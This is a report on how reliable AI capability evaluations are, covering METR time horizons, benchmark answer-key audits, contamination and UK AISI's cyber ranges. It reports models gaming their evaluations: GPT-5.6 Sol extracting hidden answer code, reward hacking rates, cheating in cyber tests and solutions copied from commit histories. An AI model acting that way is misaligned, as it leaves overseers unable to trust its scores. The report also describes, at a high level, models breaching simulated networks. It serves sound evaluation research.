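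If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after *n* straight failures is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For about 30 runs or more, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

Even a 1% success rate can matter, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the formula to the highest success rate consistent with each number of clean runs.

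| Clean runs | Highest rate still open (one-sided 95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Testers therefore need far more than 100 clean runs to rule out an attack that someone might try 100 times. That many runs are practical for a question that takes a model a few seconds, but much harder for a network attack that takes hours.

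The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, while in practice a model may always succeed at some tasks and never at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If someone treated this as a 50% chance on every task, the formula would predict that ten attempts solve 99.9% of the tasks. On METR's figures, ten attempts would solve about two thirds, because the model would keep failing the tasks it can't do.

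Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than the formula predicts, because the attacker has to recognise which attempt worked, and a failed attack on a real network may alert the defenders or get the attacker's account banned. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

### Which questions the score is about

In a test made up of written questions, the choice of questions is another source of chance. If a model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right, it will score exactly 70% every time it takes the test. But if those 100 questions are a sample of all the questions someone might have written on the subject, the model's accuracy on that wider population could easily be nine points higher or lower.

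NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, covers this distinction in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST was concerned that evaluators often confuse different measures of performance and don't adequately quantify uncertainty. AI 800-3 recommends explicit statistical models, in particular generalised linear mixed models.

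In a simple model of this kind, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly equal the model's ability plus the question's easiness:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The analyst fits this statistical model to the answers of many AI models at once. It treats the abilities as fixed quantities to estimate and the easiness values as random draws from a bell curve, whose width is also estimated. To get an AI model's accuracy on the wider population of questions, the analyst averages its predicted chance of success over the whole curve. Its chance on a question of average difficulty isn't enough. An AI model with a 73% chance on such a question might have an overall accuracy of only about 65% if difficulty varies widely, because the hard questions pull the average down more than the easy ones raise it.

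This approach also separates the sources of variation, so an evaluator can see whether repeating the questions or writing new ones would help more. It estimates the difficulty of each question too, which helps to find questions with odd results. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* reports that the analysis covered 22 models on three well-known benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions.

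The right measure depends on the claim. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions may be enough to check whether a new model beats an old one on that set. A claim about ability in virology concerns the wider population of possible virology questions. If OpenAI's 322 virology questions were independent, the margin of error on Astra's score of 55.78% would be about 5.4 points either way, and the score would still be far above the 31% threshold.

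The threshold is itself an estimate. It comes from the 78th percentile of 36 virologists' scores, and with so few people, an approximate 95% interval for that percentile runs from the 23rd-lowest score to the 33rd-lowest. This uncertainty hardly matters for Astra, but it could decide the outcome for a model that scores close to the threshold.

A mixed model treats the test questions as a random sample from a larger pool, but in practice experts write the questions that occur to them. The result therefore applies, at best, to questions that similar experts would write.

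### Questions that come in clusters

Evaluators often write several questions about one protocol, or several tasks around one piece of software. A model that gets one question about a protocol right will tend to get the others right too, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Survey statisticians have corrected for this for decades, and the advice to do so in AI testing goes back to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

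The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a cluster are. With clusters of *m* questions and a correlation *r* between results in the same cluster, the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Suppose a test has 200 questions, ten on each of 20 protocols, and the correlation is 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the test is about as precise as one with 36 independent questions. For a model that scores 60%, the margin of error grows from about 7 points to about 16. Adding more questions on the same 20 protocols would barely reduce that margin.

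### How METR calculates a time horizon

All of these problems come up in METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, a non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. One of the measure's main authors explained in a post (METR, 2026) that it is not the length of time a model can work alone, as people often assume, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

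The current method uses about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hired professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has each model attempt every task several times, usually six to eight, and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) explains the next step in a post on its modelling assumptions. It fits a curve to the results:

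*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply a slope β of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be about three hours.

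METR accounts for clusters in both its task weights and its interval. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which draws families at random, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

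### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The interval is so wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the Mythos interval, 55 hours, depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the longest tasks.

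A similar shortage had affected earlier models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 stood. It adds that the topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on them, perhaps by accident.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee concluded that the apparent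 acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

The interval for Mythos Preview fits entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but a task-by-task comparison could still show that Mythos Preview is better, even though neither horizon is known precisely. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would tend to shift both estimates in the same direction. Readers can't get this comparison from the chart because METR calculates each model's interval separately.

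Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times after METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in January. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

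The new tasks should make it easier to set an upper limit for strong models. They also add uncertainty, because people have to judge the open-ended work and METR has to estimate how long some tasks would take a human. A single horizon becomes harder to interpret if a model's success depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities before release. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks can affect the result more than the number of runs.

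### How much the analysis matters

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The software had been subtracting a penalty based on the square of the slope, a common technique (regularisation) for keeping estimates from becoming extreme, and this made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its data lie mainly to the left of the point where the curve crosses 50%, and a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

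METR then examined other choices a reasonable analyst might have made. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

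Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR calculated that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise, but it warned that the results were very uncertain.

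| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

The estimate was nearly five hours lower on private tasks alone, almost entirely because this left out a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate.

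All the values in the table lie within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But the alternatives mostly lower the estimate for recent models, so the headline figures may be somewhat too high. If a decision depends on whether a model has passed ten hours, the choice of method could determine the answer.

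### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule made a much bigger difference in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
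|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule has a drawback. If a cheating attempt counts as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

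METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on METR's judgement about the other evidence than on the time horizon.

### Errors outside the interval

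The standard result for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR got 71 hours, well above that interval, from the same runs by changing one scoring rule. The interval assumes a fixed scoring rule and covers only the uncertainty from which tasks and attempts were sampled.

The calculation also assumes that the task is sound. Suppose a server in a cyber test is misconfigured so that no attack on it can work. A model will fail all 300 runs, and the calculation will give an upper bound of 1%, the same as for a harmless model in a sound test. More runs would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

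Weak elicitation has the same effect. If the testers use a poor prompt or too small a computing budget, the interval describes how often the model succeeds with that prompt and budget. Irregular could have repeated Astra's failed attacks on hardened targets until the upper bound was very low, without learning what the model could do with the larger budget OpenAI's experts gave it.

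## Audits and repeat runs: faults in the tests themselves

Extra runs can't reveal a wrong answer key or a misconfigured server, so someone has to check each test item. In 2026, auditors did this for three well-known benchmarks, one in mathematics and two in software engineering. None measures a dangerous ability directly, but developers and forecasters use them to judge how fast models are improving. OpenAI tracks progress in coding as part of its Preparedness Framework.

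### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, almost all of them unpublished. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer compares the answer with a key. Errors in the key push scores down, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Models rarely get credit for problems they haven't solved, because the answers are usually large numbers or complicated objects that a model would hardly ever match by luck.

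Epoch AI greatly underestimated how common errors were in its FrontierMath benchmark. It had mathematicians review a random sample of problems a second time, and they found that about one in 20 needed correcting. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, when the benchmark had been in use for 19 months. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

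The mistake affected Epoch's conclusions as well as its scores. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch inferred that at least 30% were too hard for the models of the time or had faulty answer keys. If few of the faulty problems were among those already solved, models had solved nearly all the sound ones, and errors in the answer key explain most of the apparent ceiling.

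Faulty answer keys also understate the ability of strong models more than that of weak ones. Suppose the faults are spread evenly and no model gets credit on a faulty problem. A model that can solve 5% of the problems would then score about 3%, while one that can solve 90% would score only 52%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores therefore did not badly mislead anyone who wanted to know which model was best. But they put the models' level of ability far too low, which matters for safety thresholds because they depend on that level.

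GPT-5.5's reported score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 35% to 72.5% after Epoch corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed seven. Both scores come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's post that relies on secondary leaderboards. The corrections could explain the whole increase only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly every corrected problem, and other differences between the runs may have contributed.

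### Hidden tests that fail correct code

In the SWE-bench benchmarks, the model reads a description of a bug or missing feature in a real open-source project and changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original benchmark contained many unfair tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

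Eighteen months later, OpenAI published an audit of its own selection in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these problems had material faults.

OpenAI deliberately audited 138 problems that models often failed, so the fault rate among them doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If the other 362 were all sound, a perfect model with no inside knowledge could score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty problems probably explain part of that apparent slowdown.

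Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original solution that a programmer had no reason to reproduce. For example, one task asked for better handling of Python type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had left out. One task described a single issue in a mathematics library, but its tests checked three, because the original programmer had fixed all three in one change.

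OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety had also adopted it, and described it in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

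This audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task inside its code repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this closely, so the audit may have missed some faults.

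In SWE-bench Pro, overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions lower scores. Other tests check too little of the requested feature, which can raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, a contributor who had independently audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable as written. This range leaves out tasks whose only fault is lax tests, since those are easy to pass. Without such tasks, OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks fall to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the contributor's range.

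These counts are hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 80.3%. If nearly a quarter of the tasks unfairly fail correct solutions, a model that doesn't cheat should be unlikely to score above 77%. A model might pass some of those tasks by guessing the project's conventions. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

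### Answers seen in training

A model can also memorise a solution before the test, because its training data includes vast amounts of public text and code, which may contain a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it raises scores.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

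To see whether other developers' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much of the answer. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash recited both for one task when given only the task's ID. This shows that all three had seen some of the benchmark, but the test did not measure how much that raised their scores.

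The 31 nearly impossible tasks alone make up about 6% of the benchmark. Unfair tests lowered scores by failing models that had solved the task, and memorised answers raised them. The two errors partly cancelled out, so a score could look plausible and still be wrong. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't help, because each has seen different material in training.

In a test for dangerous abilities, contamination usually makes a false alarm more likely, but the evaluator has to consider what the model memorized. If the model can reproduce a published method of attack, an attacker can use that output. The evaluator would be wrong, though, to conclude from this that the model could devise a new method.

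### Scoring that a model can game

Some models get a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for many models across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

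Such large differences can distort rankings. If a test has an exploitable scorer, Gemini 3.8 Flash could beat GPT-6.2 Astra on it without being more capable. But evaluators can't use Gray Swan's rates to correct scores on other tests, because those tests have different loopholes and 25 scenarios are a small sample.

AISI, a government tester, also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. Evaluators can catch some of it by reading the record of each run, but they then have to decide how to count the attempt, as METR had to with GPT-5.6 Sol.

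Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer mathematics benchmark designed to prevent both memorised answers and gaming. Its 68 problems were unsolved as of August 2026, so there was no known solution for a model to memorise. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and the checking software is built to withstand cheating. The problem statements can still be wrong, and Epoch, which used AI to translate 18 of them into Lean, warned that errors might remain.

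### Tests that are too easy or measure the wrong thing

Even an error-free test can be useless for a decision if every leading model passes it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model has solved all of UK AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Someone who saw only the basic results would conclude that these four models were equally capable.

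Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In cyber security, evaluators have often used capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to recover a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute had moved beyond them because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers have to avoid. Such a poor proxy can cause errors in either direction, since a model could excel at the puzzles but fail to navigate a company's network, or fail a contrived puzzle but do well against ordinary systems.

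The same gap exists when the ability people fear is also useful. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government post about using AI to defend public services, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

### UK AISI's two cyber ranges

UK AISI built its cyber ranges to make the proxy more realistic. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without login details and must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines to complete all 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

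The range tests whether a model can sustain a long attack, which capture-the-flag tasks do not. But AISI's designers had planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain, so a route to the end certainly existed. AISI also acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that setting off alerts carried no penalty. These conditions make the task easier than attacking a well-defended company.

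The next range, Zero Energy, has no planted route to its target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which quotes from AISI's technical report, describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

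The model began on a separate machine with access to the network but no credentials for the company's domains. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research domain. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that objective. AISI tested three OpenAI models, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as a control.

| Model | Successes among runs that finished | Median time | Median cost |
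|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The people who build a test can badly misjudge how hard it will be for a model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range.

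GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, had done very well on the earlier range, The Last Ones. In a comparison AISI published in the summer, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, it had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A decision-maker who relied on that range alone would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol among the most dangerous models available, yet it never reached its target on Zero Energy. The Last Ones mainly tests whether a model can find and follow a route that someone has laid out. To complete Zero Energy, the Astra models had to do original security research, which involved forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing their own tools.

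AISI had also misconfigured a router in the test, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They still had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI described this as unintentionally starting "from a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

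Because of the mistake, the result supports a narrower claim than AISI planned to test. The Astra models can get from a foothold near the internal systems to control of the research domain, but these runs don't show whether they would have got in from outside. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78%, but only on the misconfigured network. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, provides more useful evidence. It failed every time on the same network, so the mistake alone did not make the task trivial.

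The simulation also differed from a real company in ways that helped the attacker. No security team watched for the attack or responded to it. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. The effect of these differences is less clear, because neglected systems often give attackers a way in. According to the news agency UNIAN, the NCSC thought that Zero Energy was probably better defended than many real networks.

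AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. It had never seen a model carry out this kind of research, and it thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Two models that succeed in every completed run have also not reached the limit of what the test can measure, but only their time and cost distinguish them.

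This reasoning is sound for the models' ability to research and carry out an attack on an undefended network. It doesn't extend to attacks on a real company with an alert security team, because the test did not measure the models' chances there, which could be much lower. The NCSC said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own.

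AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Separate results for each position would show how much the router mistake mattered.

### When several evaluators test one model

A second evaluator can catch a fault in a test that the first missed, but only if it uses a different test. SecureBio and OpenAI got similar virology scores for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that both ran the tests properly. But both used questions from SecureBio, so their agreement does little to show that the questions measure laboratory skill.

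Even a single evaluator's figures for the same model can change between reports. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, but gave the figure as 68.6% in its later report on GPT-5.5. AISI initially counted two completions of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5 in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later counted three. Differences this small would matter only if a decision depended on a very fine margin.

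The British and American institutes have tested several models together, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. They concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. NIST reports that Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of any of the 41 targets in ExploitBench, whereas the most capable models averaged 20. It also did significantly worse on The Last Ones, AISI's own cyber range. A gap on two different tests is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them. But any weaknesses in the design of The Last Ones also affect American tests that use it. And a joint conclusion doesn't show how far the two institutes would have differed if they had worked separately.

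The wider network of government institutes has also held joint exercises. One, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyber attacks. AISI says the exercise was meant to improve the methods for such tests. Better methods should help institutes avoid known mistakes, but improving them is a different aim from measuring how often institutes would reach different verdicts on the same model.

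The best comparison comes from AISI and Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on separately built tests. AISI used Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results by difficulty for challenges on real software and hardware.

| Irregular's difficulty level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

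The two evaluators agree that Astra is the stronger model, but their results give very different impressions of the gap. OpenAI also considers Astra stronger, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that AISI's findings were in line with the company's decision to class both Astra models as Critical. Astra always completed Zero Energy, and the other model never did. On Irregular's hard challenges, Astra succeeded a little over twice as often, and on the elite challenges the two models performed equally. A government would therefore restrict Astra if its threshold were completing Zero Energy, but not if it were completing an elite challenge.

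Irregular's difficulty levels are also an uncertain guide to what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the labelled difficulty rose, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. If the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, Astra's failure on the elite ones is weaker evidence of a limit to its ability than the label "elite" suggests.

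## Controlled experiments: how much ability a test can miss

GPT-6 Astra might have solved some of Irregular's elite challenges with a better harness, a larger computing budget or expert guidance. Researchers measure the effect of such conditions by running the same model on the same tasks and changing one condition at a time. They have done this for the harness, the computing budget, the number of attempts and further training, all of which contribute to the elicitation gap. There is much less evidence on expert help.

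### One model, two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a model learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, published two scores for Astra on the model's release day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Both tests used the same model, so the software around it accounts for nearly all of the 37-point difference.

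Critics objected that rival developers can't use the second harness. That is a good reason to rank models by their scores on the first. But in a test for a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more if users can get the same features, because an attacker has no reason to choose a neutral harness. If ARC Prize had used only the Standard harness, its results would not have shown that Astra could score 37 points higher.

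This is a single comparison on puzzles, so it doesn't show how much a better harness would raise scores in cyber security or biology. Harnesses can also lower a score by accident. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### Larger budgets

EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October. It has 21 long machine-learning tasks. For each one, the model gets 12 hours on a computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data. In 28% of runs, the models used these resources to train new components or a new model.

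| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about three points each time the budget doubled, both below and above $50, so it would probably score higher still with more than $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only about one point per doubling, so its disadvantage grew from 20 points to 29. An evaluator who tested both models with $10 would underestimate both, especially the stronger one. EconoTimes gives no margins of error, and there were only 21 tasks, so Kimi's small gain could be due to chance.

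In a larger study of this kind, UK AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with far more computing than evaluators usually allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cyber security when the budget rose from the usual level to the study's limit.

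| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

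A larger computing budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times the usual one. The two software benchmarks seem insensitive to budget because evaluators already allow a lot of computing on them. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates in software engineering rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

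An attacker can usually check whether an exploit works, so this explanation would predict large gains in cyber security. AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and found that all ten were still improving at the limit. It measured the improvement as follows:

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Here *g* is the number of points a model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. AISI counted a model as still improving if *g* was at least one point. A gain of about 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget was enough, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. Each model made 355 runs, so each success was worth 0.28 points, and two extra successes would meet the standard. So no model had clearly reached its limit, but some may have been close.

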